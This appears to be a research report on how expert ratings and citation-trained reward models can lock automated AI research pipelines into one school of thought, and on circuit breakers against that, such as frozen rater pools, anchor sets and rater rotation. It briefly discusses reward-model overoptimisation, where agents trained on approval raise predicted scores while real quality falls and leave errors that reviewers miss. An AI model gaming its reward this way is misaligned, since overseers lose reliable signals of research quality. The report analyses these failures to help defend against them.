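# Circuit breakers against rater-driven lock-in in automated research pipelines

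## How expert ratings can narrow an automated research programme

In an automated research pipeline, AI agents propose, run and write up research, and humans or automated systems judge which work to keep or reward. In fields where no quick test settles whether a result is right, that judgment comes largely from raters, human experts who score research outputs or choose between them. Because expert time is scarce, developers can use ratings to train a reward model, which predicts the score that raters would give to new work. They then use its predictions to train the agents.

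Raters learn what good work looks like partly by reading their field, so once agents produce much of the field's output, raters take some of their standards from text that earlier ratings shaped. This feedback loop can lead to lock-in, where one set of ideas stays dominant because the process that should test it has come to depend on it. A circuit breaker is a rule for interrupting such a loop. Hardly anyone has tried one in a research pipeline, so most of the evidence comes from related settings such as auditing, peer review and nuclear regulation.

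### The loop, step by step

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, is a useful running example because some researchers already propose automating it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe how this might happen in stages. At an early stage, agents optimise against alignment metrics, build test environments and monitor other models, while people set the direction and judge what the evidence shows overall. Later, the agents invent the metrics and propose research directions, and people evaluate the results, much as a funding body evaluates the output of a grant. This is a plan, and no laboratory's programme matches it in full.

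Suppose the agents have written a batch of papers. Experts then rate them, either with scores or by picking the better of two. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, use a standard rule for such choices, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every item a hidden reward r and sets the chance that a rater prefers A to B at

e^(τ·r(A)) / (e^(τ·r(A)) + e^(τ·r(B)))

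where τ fixes how sharply people choose. Two papers with equal rewards split the raters evenly. If A's reward exceeds B's by 1 and τ is 1, about 73% of choices go to A. Fitting a reward model to comparisons means finding rewards that reproduce the choices people made. Nothing in the fit records why a rater preferred a paper, so sound method and familiar vocabulary count alike if both predict approval. (A reward model can also learn from citations in place of expert scores.)

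Developers next train the agents to write papers that the reward model scores highly. This improves the papers up to a point, but further training leads to overoptimisation, where the predicted score keeps rising while the quality it should track falls. Bowkis and colleagues add that training on approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch, and that agents with the same weights and training data tend to make correlated mistakes. They offer these as arguments about where automated research is heading, with some examples from current models.

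Parts of this pipeline exist. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes models fine-tuned to write research plans. LLM judges, which are large language models that score outputs in place of human raters, compared these plans with those of the untuned models. Agreement between pairs of judges was measured with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and most values were below 0.30. A pipeline that replaced one judge with another would therefore have rewarded noticeably different plans.

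The loop closes when people who have read the agents' work become the next raters. The evidence for this link is indirect. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) collects findings that writers who take ideas from a language model produce stories that readers find individually more creative but more similar as a set, and that speakers converge on the models' vocabulary. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which a biased writing assistant shifted its users' opinions on the topic they were writing about. These studies concern ordinary writers and users, so it is only a reasonable guess that an alignment researcher's sense of a good paper would shift in the same way.

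### Two schools, one paper

The loop matters more when it is harder to test the raters' judgments against results. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Checking a proof is crisp because experts agree on whether it is valid. Judging what an experiment on a small model implies about a future, more capable one is fuzzy, because reasonable experts differ and no one can check the answer in time. In capabilities research, a result can usually be tested on a benchmark within days. The equivalent test in alignment would be to see whether a deployed system does something harmful, and nobody can safely run that test on a powerful system just to grade a paper. Researchers therefore use proxies, whose validity they then have to debate.

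*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, for example, describes a debate within interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. The debate is between a pragmatic school, which grounds its work in measurable safety tasks, and an ambitious school, which wants a full understanding of networks from the bottom up. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, makes the ambitious case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. One of his examples is research on sparse circuits, where a circuit is a part of a network that accounts for one behaviour. A well-known 2022 paper needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain a simple behaviour. The sparse approach explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

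A rater from the ambitious school would probably score the sparse-circuit paper high, because the circuit is small enough to understand in a day and the researchers checked it by disabling everything outside it. A pragmatic rater would probably ask which safety problem the method solves on a model that people use, and would find little, since the team trained new models and Gao grants that the approach cannot scale to frontier systems. Both raters can point to measurements. Gao argues that his school has good feedback loops, because researchers can test a circuit's faithfulness and no existing method comes close to a perfect score on the strictest tests. But no measurement currently shows which rater's standard predicts safer AI.

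Surveys show the same division. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, found a variance of 2.95 in seven experts' importance ratings for feature and circuit analysis, compared with 0.44 in fourteen experts' ratings for evaluation methods. Seven is a small sample, but the gap is wide. If a pipeline recruited ten raters and seven happened to be pragmatists, its reward model would learn a pragmatic standard, its agents would write pragmatic papers, and students would learn the field from those papers. The ambitious programme could disappear from the pipeline without anyone showing that it fails.

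### Noise, strictness, learning and lock-in

That outcome would be hard to distinguish from several harmless ones using the scores alone. For example, a rater might give the sparse-circuit paper 5 out of 10 in January and 7 in December, even though the paper has not changed.

When a rater scores the same paper differently on two occasions, the difference may be random noise. The rater gives 5 on some days and 7 on others, the scores scatter around a stable average, and collecting more of them reduces the problem. The rater may instead have become more lenient, in which case scores for all papers rise by a similar amount, their order stays the same, and a team can correct for the shift once it has measured it. Drift is a change over time in the score that the same rater or judge gives to an unchanged item, and a change in strictness is its simplest form.

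Scores can also change for only one kind of paper. Perhaps, between January and December, another group used sparse circuits to find a hidden fault in a model, and independent tests confirmed the fault. The rater then has a reason to think better of the method, and a safeguard that forced the score back to 5 would discard what the rater had learned. Lock-in changes scores just as selectively, but without any such confirmation. The rater has spent a year reading papers that take sparse circuits for granted, and agents wrote those papers because earlier ratings rewarded the approach. The two cases differ in how raters respond to bad results. A rater who learned from evidence lowers the method's score after a failed test, whereas in a locked-in field raters give the test itself a poor rating, or nobody runs it.

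Asking people to re-rate old papers can show how noisy and strict their ratings are, but it cannot distinguish learning from lock-in. Doing that requires evidence from outside the loop, such as a replication, a prediction that came true, or the judgment of people who had not read the agents' work.

Disagreement between experts is also less random than one might hope. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses on mental health. The intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variance in ratings reflected real differences between the responses. Much of the rest was systematic, because the raters worked from different clinical frameworks. On some factors, a high score from one rater went with low scores from the others. Averaging such ratings produces a compromise between frameworks that changes with the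 panel's membership.

Expert raters can reach high agreement. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes a benchmark on which people rate conceptual arguments against a detailed seven-dimension rubric, then discuss large disagreements and revise their ratings. From about 50 arguments that four to six people rated independently, its developers estimate that the best attainable correlation with the expert ratings is around 0.85. But raters can agree either because they are all correct or because they have all adopted the same standard, which may come from very few people. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* announces more than 1,000 rated critiques of positions, intended for AI safety work. One person, Emery Cooper, rated the vast majority, and three colleagues each cross-checked more than 100. The ratings were evidently made with care, but a reward model trained on them would mostly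 learn Cooper's standard.

### A mathematical model of lock-in

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) worked out when a loop of this kind carries a group away from the truth. In their model, N agents estimate one unknown number μ. In the running example, μ could be the true value of a research approach, with one AI system and N − 1 human raters as the agents. In every round, each agent makes a private measurement of μ with random, independent error. The precision of the average of an agent's own measurements, defined as the reciprocal of its variance, grows with the number of rounds t as t/σ², where σ² is the variance of one measurement.

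Agents also listen to each other. Besides the private average, each holds an aggregate belief that combines its own measurements with what others report, and it shows others only the aggregate. A trust weight w(i,j) sets how much of j's claimed precision agent i accepts: 0 means that i ignores j, 1 means that i takes j's claim at face value, and 0.2 means that i counts a fifth of it. Writing p for private precision and q for the precision of the aggregate belief, the update is

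q_i(t+1) = p_i(t+1) + Σ_j w(i,j) · q_j(t)

and the new aggregate belief is the average of the agent's own measurements and the others' reported beliefs, each weighted by its term in this sum.

The problem is that raters count their own opinions twice. A rater gives the AI system her opinion, and the system blends it with everyone else's and reports the result. She treats the report as independent information, although it includes her own earlier opinion. In the next round, the system learns from her inflated confidence and passes it on.

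Whether this does lasting harm depends on the size of the weights. Let the AI system give each rater the trust weight λ₁, which represents how strongly it learns from human preferences, and let each rater give the AI system the weight λ₂. Raters do not talk to each other. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group converges on the truth if (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ is at most 1, and that above 1 it almost surely does not. Their general theorem covers any network of trust and uses the spectral radius of the matrix of weights, roughly the factor by which confidence multiplies in each round as it circulates. With one AI system in the middle, the spectral radius is the square root of (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂. (The theorem as printed carries the symbol for the private average, but the proof tracks the aggregate belief. The claim only makes sense for the aggregate, since an average of ever more independent measurements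 reaches the truth whatever anyone else believes.)

The threshold is sharp because private evidence accumulates steadily, one measurement at a time, while borrowed confidence grows exponentially above the threshold. New measurements then count for less and less relative to the confidence the group already claims, and the errors of the first few rounds stay in the belief permanently. In simulations of the equations, fifteen runs with a product of 0.9 moved towards the truth, while every run at 1.1 settled on a false value.

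With 40 raters and both trust weights set at 0.2, the product is 40 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.6, so beliefs lock in. If each measurement counts as one unit of precision, the update rule has each rater claiming the precision of about 78 measurements after 10 rounds, having made 10. That is still legitimate in a sense, because the 41 agents have made 410 measurements between them. By round 20 the rater claims about 1,090, but the whole group has made only 820. By round 30 the rater claims roughly 11,800, and the group has made 1,230.

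If 20 of the raters stop seeing the AI system's output but the system still learns from them, their weight λ₂ is zero and they add nothing to the circulating confidence. The general theorem replaces the product with a sum over raters of each rater's two weights multiplied together. The 20 raters who still see the output contribute 20 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8, and beliefs now converge on the truth. At round 30, an exposed rater claims precision equivalent to about 214 measurements, well within what the group has collected. With these weights, the threshold is 25 exposed raters. These figures are calculated from the theorem, and nobody has tried the arrangement on real raters.

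Several of the model's assumptions would fail in a research pipeline. It assumes that raters measure the truth directly in every round, but a rater of alignment papers may have no contact with the truth except through papers. It also assumes that raters' errors are independent and cancel out, but experts from one school share errors. Expert judgment may be biased from the start, whatever the raters read, and if everyone starts with the same bias, staying below the threshold only guarantees convergence on a biased answer. Real raters also confer, which the model leaves out, and additional trust between people can only raise the spectral radius or leave it unchanged.

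Other departures from the model make the threshold look too pessimistic. A rater who knows that the AI system learned from her can discount its reports. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking, and abilities that models acquire without human opinion, as forces that work against lock-in. They also note that people trust each member of a large group less. This last point matters because the product grows with the number of raters only if λ₁ stays fixed. If the system gave each of the 40 raters a weight of 1/40, the product would fall to 0.2, and adding raters would no longer raise it. Nobody has measured either weight in a working pipeline, so the threshold of 1 is not usable as an operating limit. The model does show that cutting some people off from the output can protect the whole group, including those who keep reading it.

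### Simulations and chat records

Qiu and colleagues also looked for the effect beyond their equations, by simulating 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. They gave the simulated people opinions on four contested topics from a Reddit debating forum. The same model played an authority that could see the group's opinions. In each round, every simulated person consulted the authority and then updated their opinions. Across eight runs, the opinions started spread out and ended tightly clustered near one end or the other of a scale from 0 to 1.

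The simulation's set-up made opinions likely to cluster. The prompts described the authority as an expert and told the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words. The simulated people also received no new evidence about the topics, whereas in the mathematical model a steady supply of new evidence works against the loop. The simulation therefore shows that language models will converge when they defer to a summary of their own opinions, but not whether new evidence would have prevented this.

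To study real behaviour, the researchers used WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people held with a ChatGPT mirror site over about a year. They extracted the concepts in the users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity as the typical distance between two randomly chosen concepts in the tree. The main analysis covered concepts about morality, politics or religion.

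Diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4. Among users of GPT-3.5-turbo, diversity across all concepts also fell, but the diversity of value-laden concepts rose by a statistically significant amount. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have learned more ways to use a versatile tool. They also considered whether specialised work had moved from one model to the other, but found that this would not explain the difference between the models on value-laden topics.

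The study also tested whether the trend bent downward when the site switched to a new model version, presumably one trained on newer human data. On the main measure, it did at all three switches the study could examine. One alternative measure pointed upward at one switch, just short of significance. In a further analysis of the most active 1% of users, which controlled for user identity, all six measures pointed to lower diversity after version updates, but only two reached significance, and the main one did not (p = 0.07).

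Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they do not know why the drops occur. Other events around the same dates could have changed the trend. Falling diversity also does not by itself show lock-in, since a group that is learning something true will lose diversity too, and the WildChat measures do not record who was right. Finally, the people in the data were chatting, not rating research that would train the next model.

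### Which idea wins, and what fixed data can do

In Qiu and colleagues' model, the AI system passes opinions around. Wei and colleagues study a loop that is closer to a research pipeline. People choose among a model's outputs, the chosen outputs train the next version, and people's preferences drift towards what the model produces. If training uses only the chosen outputs, any option with a large enough head start in both the model's output and people's preferences eventually takes over completely, which Wei and colleagues call "winner lock-in".

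One experiment used an image generator and CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures in ten classes. Each round, the generator made 10,000 images, a simulated user kept 5,000, and the generator trained on those. When the user initially preferred aeroplanes, their share rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. An initial preference for cats led cats to dominate in the same way. When 90% of each training batch came from CIFAR-10 instead, all ten classes stayed close to equal shares, whatever the user's initial preference.

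Wei and colleagues prove that all starting points lead to one stable outcome if the share of model-made data is small enough. At the sharpness of choice used in the experiment (τ = 5), their condition requires a share of less than one part in ten billion. They say that this bound is a worst case and that larger shares can work in practice. The proof therefore does not cover the stability seen at a 10% share, which is an experimental finding from mostly single runs with simulated users. The stable outcome may also be wrong, because the fixed data determine where the system settles. A research pipeline that mixed in a fixed stock of human-approved papers would inherit any mistakes made by the people who approved them.

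### Circuit breakers

Both models suggest that a pipeline can avoid lock-in if something outside the feedback loop keeps enough influence over it. Stating this principle in a policy document changes little. In this report, a circuit breaker is a rule that specifies a trigger, an action that interrupts the loop, and the condition for resuming.

Under one hypothetical rule, the current raters score 50 old papers every quarter, and the team compares their scores with the stored original ratings. If the average for any school of work has moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale, the team stops training agents on the reward model. Training resumes when people who have not read the pipeline's output have rated a fresh sample and the reward model predicts their scores to within an agreed margin. The rule requires the team to act on a change in ratings, whereas a chart that only displays the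 change is monitoring. It also sets a condition for resuming, because a halt without one tends to end when someone loses patience.

The trigger can also be a date, so the team need not detect anything. Five kinds of safeguard could supply some or all of these parts. The first is a stable reference, which can be a frozen rater pool, meaning a fixed group of people retained for later judgments, or an anchor set, meaning a fixed collection of items with stored human ratings that judges score again later to check whether their standards have changed. Rater rotation replaces raters on a schedule, so that no group stays long enough to be shaped by its own influence on the pipeline. A sunset clause makes a reward model lapse at a set point unless someone renews it. A dissent review requires a reviewer to argue against the favoured conclusion before the team accepts it. Held-out human judgment comes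 from people who see neither the pipeline's output nor, as far as possible, other AI-written text. Unlike the 20 shielded raters in the example with 40, these people never supply training data.

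## A reward model trained on citations, and whether AI narrows research

Citations are an easy substitute for expert ratings because researchers produce them anyway. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on citations and used it to train a second model to propose research ideas, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. They define "scientific taste" as the ability to recognise and propose ideas with high potential impact, and a paper's potential impact as its expected total citations. Under this definition, a wrong idea has high impact as long as people keep citing it.

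### Learning from citations

Tong and colleagues started with 2.1 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv through 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date, because older papers and papers in larger fields collect more citations. They kept a pair for training only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the larger count, and they labeled the more-cited paper as preferred. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

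The reward model, called Scientific Judge, reads the two papers' titles and abstracts, reasons in writing and picks a winner. During training, it received a reward of 1 when its pick matched the citation counts and 0 when it did not. The algorithm sampled several answers for each pair and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Because the Judge sees only titles and abstracts, it has little chance to learn how to check a method.

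The main test used 1,000 pairs of papers from outside the training set. The Judge compared each pair twice, with the order of the papers swapped, and an answer counted only if it was right both times. A model that always picks the first paper would score 0, and one that picks at random would score 25% on average. The table gives results for the version that did best on this test, which was built on the open model Qwen3-30B.

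| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs from the same fields and period as the training data | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| 904 pairs of papers from 2025 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Physics pairs, after training on computer science only | 64.4 | 70.9 |
| Mathematics pairs, after training on computer science only | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| 611 pairs ranked by review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8 | 88.5 |
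| 599 pairs ranked by online attention | 78.1 | 86.3 |

Training on computer science alone raised accuracy in physics by 6.5 points, compared with 16.8 points when the training data included physics. Some of what the Judge learned therefore carries over between fields, but most does not. Accuracy still rose by 8 to 12 points when both papers in a pair had links to the same faculty member or covered closely matched topics, so the Judge was not simply favouring well-known groups or fashionable subjects.

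The gains are smaller than they look. GPT-5.4 Thinking reached 81.6% on the main test without any special training, and chance could explain a one-point lead over it on 1,000 pairs. Inconsistent answers also count as wrong, so part of the improvement may come from answering more consistently. The smallest model scored 5.3% before training, far below a coin toss, which suggests that it mostly chose by position.

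Tong and colleagues then trained Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper's title and abstract and proposes a follow-up idea. For each of 4,000 highly cited papers from the first seven months of 2025, the Thinker wrote a group of G ideas, and a smaller version of the Judge compared every idea with every other. The reward for an idea was its share of wins:

r = (number of ideas in the group that it beats) / (G − 1)

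In a group of eight, an idea that beats five of the other seven receives a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71. The rule ranks ideas only against each other, so the best of eight poor ideas can receive as high a reward as the best of eight good ones.

Three LLM judges compared the Thinker's ideas with those of the same model before training. By majority vote, the larger Thinker won 81.5% of comparisons on papers from the training months and 83.0% on later papers. When Tong and colleagues replaced the Judge with an ordinary language model as the reward model, the trained model still won 73.0% and 70.5%. Equally good ideas would win 50%, so more than half of the improvement came without training on citations. One possible reason is that language models tend to rate similar ideas highly, whether they act as reward model or as evaluator. The win rates include no human judgments, and nobody carried out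 the proposed studies, which Tong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

### Where the loop would close

The Judge learned from papers published before the Thinker existed, so the Thinker could not influence its own reward. That would change if agents carried out the Thinker's ideas and published the results. Other researchers and agents would cite some of those papers. If a team later replaced the Judge with one trained on newer citations, the new Judge would learn partly from papers that the old one had favoured. Tong and colleagues do not report training a Judge on papers that a Thinker had shaped.

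The labels could be wrong even if every citation were sincere. Suppose the ambitious and pragmatic schools of interpretability each published 100 papers last year in the same subfield, and every new paper cites 10 of last year's papers from its own school. If each school publishes another 100 papers this year, last year's papers average 10 citations each, and a typical pair of papers from the two schools fails the 8-citation rule. If a pipeline then adds 100 papers to the ambitious school's output this year, that school's older papers average 20 citations while the pragmatic school's still average 10. The gap of 10 is half the larger count, so a typical pair enters the training set with the ambitious paper marked as better. The next Judge would learn to prefer that school, although nobody has found out anything new about either approach.

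In this example, the advantage lasts only while the school is growing. If its output stayed at 200 papers a year, each paper would again receive 10 citations. However, a Judge trained during the growth would reward further papers of the same kind, which would help the growth continue. Whether this effect would fade or compound depends on trust weights like those in Qiu and colleagues' lock-in threshold, and nobody has measured those weights for citations.

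Testing the Judge on later papers might not reveal the problem. If a pipeline publishes papers the Judge scores highly and other authors build on them, the Judge's predictions become partly self-fulfilling, and its accuracy could rise while the field becomes locked in. Review scores and online attention are also forms of approval, so the Judge's success at predicting them is good evidence that it has learned what research communities like, but not that the papers were right.

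### One researcher's fixed judgments

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, describe a system that learns from a fixed set of ratings by one researcher. They took 400 real requests for research ideas, had five language models each write one idea per request, and collected ratings of all 2,000 ideas from two PhD researchers and three LLM judges. They trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a small language model to write ideas.

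Nothing the small model writes can change its reward model, so no feedback loop can form inside the system. But if new evidence changed a researcher's views, the researcher would have to rate ideas again before the system reflected the change. Gu and colleagues leave the problem of changing preferences to future work.

They first checked how often each reward model ranked two ideas in the same order as a given rater, using 80 requests kept out of training. The model trained on a rater's own scores always did best, though sometimes only narrowly. On the first PhD researcher's ratings, the model trained on that researcher's scores was right for 76.6% of pairs, and the model trained on the other PhD researcher's scores was right for 74.7%. The models trained on LLM judges' scores were right for 46% to 67% of pairs on the two researchers' ratings. Part of that gap may be because those models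 also received a literature review. Even so, it is a reason for caution about using LLM judges as stand-ins for particular people.

Next, the raters compared the tailored ideas with ideas from GPT-4.1, an older general-purpose model, without knowing which was which. The PhD researchers preferred the tailored ideas in 19 and 17 of 30 pairs. Random choices would produce 19 or more wins about one time in ten, and 17 or more about three times in ten, so the human evidence is weak. The LLM judges preferred the tailored ideas in 43 to 52 of 76 pairs.

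Gu and colleagues tested whether the ideas suit one rater in particular, which beating GPT-4.1 does not show. They had LLM judges choose between ideas tailored to them and ideas tailored to another LLM judge. The judges chose the ideas tailored to them in 63% to 97% of pairs. No people took part in this test, and nobody has carried out the ideas to see whether they lead to good research.

Each of the five systems had a personal reward model for its researcher, but during training the same LLM deducted points from all of them for weaknesses such as poor novelty or feasibility. Gu and colleagues removed parts of one system and asked the LLM judge it served to compare each reduced version with the full system. The judge preferred the full system to the version without the personal reward model in 51 of 76 pairs, and to the version without the shared quality check in 69 of 76. Personal reward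 models could therefore still pull a field in one direction if they all relied on the same check.

### Do AI-assisted papers cover fewer topics?

If such loops were already at work, we might expect research to be narrowing. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for this in 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They excluded computer science and mathematics, where much of the work develops AI methods instead of applying them. They trained a language model to recognise AI use from titles and abstracts, and the model classified 310,957 papers (0.75%) as using AI. Its F1 score against expert labels, which penalises both missed papers and false alarms, was 0.875 out of 1.

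Hao and colleagues measured breadth by representing each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and calculating how far random batches of papers spread out. The median spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers, and it was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues interpret this as researchers crowding around popular problems without building on each other's work.

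Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, found a similar pattern in over 227 million works from 46 fields, published between 1960 and 2024. An LLM classified the methods mentioned in the abstracts as AI or not. In a check against 911 abstracts coded by people, 83% of the LLM's AI labels were right, and it found 96% of the AI-based works. In most fields, the share of works in the five most common topics was about 20 percentage points higher among AI-based works than among others. The method probably misses a lot of AI use, because many abstracts do not mention it. In a sample from the journal PLOS ONE, the LLM classified 7.6% of papers as AI-based from the full text but only 2.1% from the abstract.

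Both studies compare one group of papers with another, so neither shows that science as a whole has narrowed. Papers that share a method probably tend to cluster where the method works. Hao and colleagues found that data availability appeared to be a major factor in AI use, while a topic's funding priority and earlier impact were almost unrelated to it. AI papers make up 0.75% of the total, so they could cluster tightly without much effect on the whole. Hao and colleagues also say they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

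Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, instead followed whole disciplines from year to year, using the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each discipline and year, they drew 100,000 random pairs of papers and measured the distance between the scientific terms in each pair, from 0 if the two papers use the same terms equally often to 1 if they have no terms in common.

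The average distance stayed almost flat in physics and mathematics. In computer science it fell by 0.016 over the decade, at a nearly steady rate, and the decline began well before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Since then it has slowed from about 0.0019 a year to 0.0011. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline to the field's growing focus on deep learning and, later, generative AI.

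Papers in the health and life sciences seemed to become alike much faster after 2022, mostly because journals had been standardising boilerplate such as licence notices and conflict-of-interest statements. After Bekkerman and colleagues filtered out 105 such terms, a faster decline in diversity remained in the health sciences, but the evidence for it disappeared when they left out 2025. They had only three years of data after 2022, and they say their analysis can put an upper limit on any acceleration but cannot rule one out.

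The measure would also miss lock-in within a small field. Suppose one subfield publishes 1% of a discipline's papers. Only one random pair in 10,000 would consist of two papers from that subfield. If those papers became so similar that their average distance fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the discipline's average would fall by about 0.00004, a fortieth of the average yearly fall in computer science. One school of interpretability could therefore displace the other without visibly changing such data.

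### Narrow topics and changed standards

Even if a field has clearly narrowed, it may not have locked in. Its researchers may have learned something, as with the WildChat conversations. In much of computer science, for example, benchmarks could show that deep learning outperformed its rivals.

Researchers may also change topics without changing their minds about what good work is. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. A scientist could respond to those rewards by moving to a topic with plenty of data, while still believing that a neglected topic matters more. Conversely, raters who came to trust only benchmark scores could apply that standard to many topics without changing any measure of topic diversity.

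None of the three studies includes repeated ratings of the same papers, so none can show whether anyone's standards changed. Retractions are more direct evidence of whether approval tracks quality. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that AI-based works were more likely than others to receive a citation within three years, but in many fields journals also retracted them more often. In dentistry, the retraction rate was 0.92 per 1,000 AI-based works, compared with 0.44 for other works. In the physical sciences and engineering, however, AI-based works had the highest retraction rate in only 4 of 17 fields. Closer scrutiny of AI-based work may explain some of the difference. The citation advantage exists within fields, so pairing papers by field and date would not remove it. Training a reward model the way the Judge was trained would therefore reward these papers for their extra citations, and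 the training labels would contain no information about the retractions.

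## Keeping the same raters: scientists and Chatbot Arena voters who re-judged unchanged items

A team could keep a frozen rater pool and go back to it whenever it began to doubt its working raters. This works only if the pool's members keep roughly the same standards, or if the team can measure how far those standards have moved. In two studies, people judged unchanged items again, with scientists rating research ideas in one and members of the public comparing chatbots in the other.

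### Sixty-three scientists and one repeated idea

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University to rate research ideas on two occasions, with a median gap of 23 days. Each time, a researcher saw seven ideas. Six came from an AI system, and the seventh was a control item, an unchanged item that the same person rates more than once. It summarised a published paper close to the researcher's field. All seven had the same format, and the researchers did not know that one would return. They scored each idea from 0 to 10 for overall quality and rated it on eight criteria, including originality, clarity and effectiveness. The two waves produced 7,938 ratings.

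The control idea's average quality score rose by 0.44 points (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), which was not statistically significant (P = 0.121). When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test under several rules for excluding outliers, the rise stayed between 0.31 and 0.48 points but was significant under only one rule, which removed three people. The study therefore leaves open whether the researchers as a group became more lenient.

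The evidence that individuals were inconsistent is much clearer. The intraclass correlation between the two waves was 0.586, so about 59% of the variance in the control scores came from differences that persisted, and the rest came from people giving the same idea a different score. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points to show with confidence that their view had changed. In the running example, a rater moved the sparse-circuit paper from 5 to 7, which could easily be noise if that rater is as variable as these were.

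The study also tested whether an AI system could learn from the first set of ratings. For each researcher, an LLM judge chose six ideas to show from a stock of 100 written by AI. In the first wave, the judge weighted the eight criteria by preset values. Before the second wave, Zhang and colleagues refitted the judge to the ratings of the 41 faculty members who had answered the first survey. The newly chosen ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, which many studies would have reported as an improvement. But when Zhang and colleagues subtracted the change in each researcher's control score from the change in that researcher's scores for AI ideas, the average was −0.156, so no gain remained.

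The corrected figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from −0.766 to 0.454 that includes both zero and the original gain of 0.29. The correction also assumes that the AI ideas' scores would have risen as much as the control idea's if their quality had stayed the same, and other results in the study cast some doubt on that. On average, 2.78 of the six AI ideas in the second wave had already appeared in the first. The ideas that appeared in only one wave gained 0.57 points, while the whole set gained 0.29, so the repeated AI ideas' scores must have barely changed. A rough calculation that ignores how the overlap varied between researchers puts their change at about −0.03 points. If those ideas did not share the control idea's rise, subtracting that rise from all the AI scores corrects too much.

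A separate group of 24 researchers rated the same seven ideas in both waves, and their scores rose by 0.13 points, which was also not significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why the control idea's score rose more, including that researchers who had seen more AI-written ideas came to think better of the human-written one. That would be a change in relative preference, but the study cannot test it.

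### How many raters a pool needs

The size of the Duke sample limits what it could detect, and a frozen pool would face the same limit. Dividing the rise of 0.44 points by the spread of individual changes, about 2.2 points, gives a standardised effect of 0.198. For a test at the usual 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of this size, the number of raters must be about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.198)² ≈ 200

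The 63 researchers gave the study only about a 35% chance. (This treats the observed rise as the true one, which may be wrong in either direction.)

A team worried about lock-in needs to know whether papers from one school have gained on papers from another, not just whether scores have risen overall. If each rater re-rates one paper from each school, and the two scores vary independently, the difference between the two changes has twice the variance of a single change, so the team needs twice as many raters. The table applies the same calculation to larger shifts.

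| Shift on a ten-point scale | Raters needed to detect a change on one paper | Raters needed to detect one school gaining on another |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | about 200 | about 400 |
| 1 | about 40 | about 80 |
| 2 | about 12 | about 21 |

Few specialised fields could set aside 400 experts, but a team can partly make up for having fewer raters by asking each one to re-rate more papers. Ratings from the 24 researchers who re-rated all seven ideas gave a confidence interval 0.75 points wide, compared with 1.13 points for the 63 who re-rated one control idea. Extra papers help less if a rater's scores tend to rise or fall together, because each one then adds less information. Zhang and colleagues used one control idea to keep the survey to 20 or 30 minutes, but recommend using several in future.

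The team must also decide how strong the evidence must be to stop the pipeline. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which is responsible for the US national school assessment, has used a complete circuit breaker for human raters. Current raters rescored old answers, and a supervisor divided the average difference between the two sets of scores by its standard error to obtain a t statistic. According to NCES's *t statistics*, raters had to stop if the value was outside the range −1.5 to 1.5. They resumed only after the trainer and supervisor had agreed on a remedy, usually retraining or a discussion of example answers.

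The NCES threshold is deliberately easy to cross. With many answers, it would stop raters about 15% of the time even when their standards had not changed. The rise for the Duke control idea had a t statistic of about 1.57, which is not significant by the conventional test but would have halted scoring under this rule. With the same threshold, a pool would need about 140 raters instead of 200 to have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise. Whether the extra false alarms are worth it depends on how much harm a pause does compared with training on shifted ratings.

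The school assessment does not depend on keeping the same scorers. In 2022, 231 people scored about 1.5 million reading responses. NCES trains its scorers on one question at a time, using a written guide with real student answers as examples, and gives them responses from earlier years to score again. Researchers have no comparable guide for deciding whether an interpretability paper will help make future AI systems safer, which is one reason to consider keeping the same raters.

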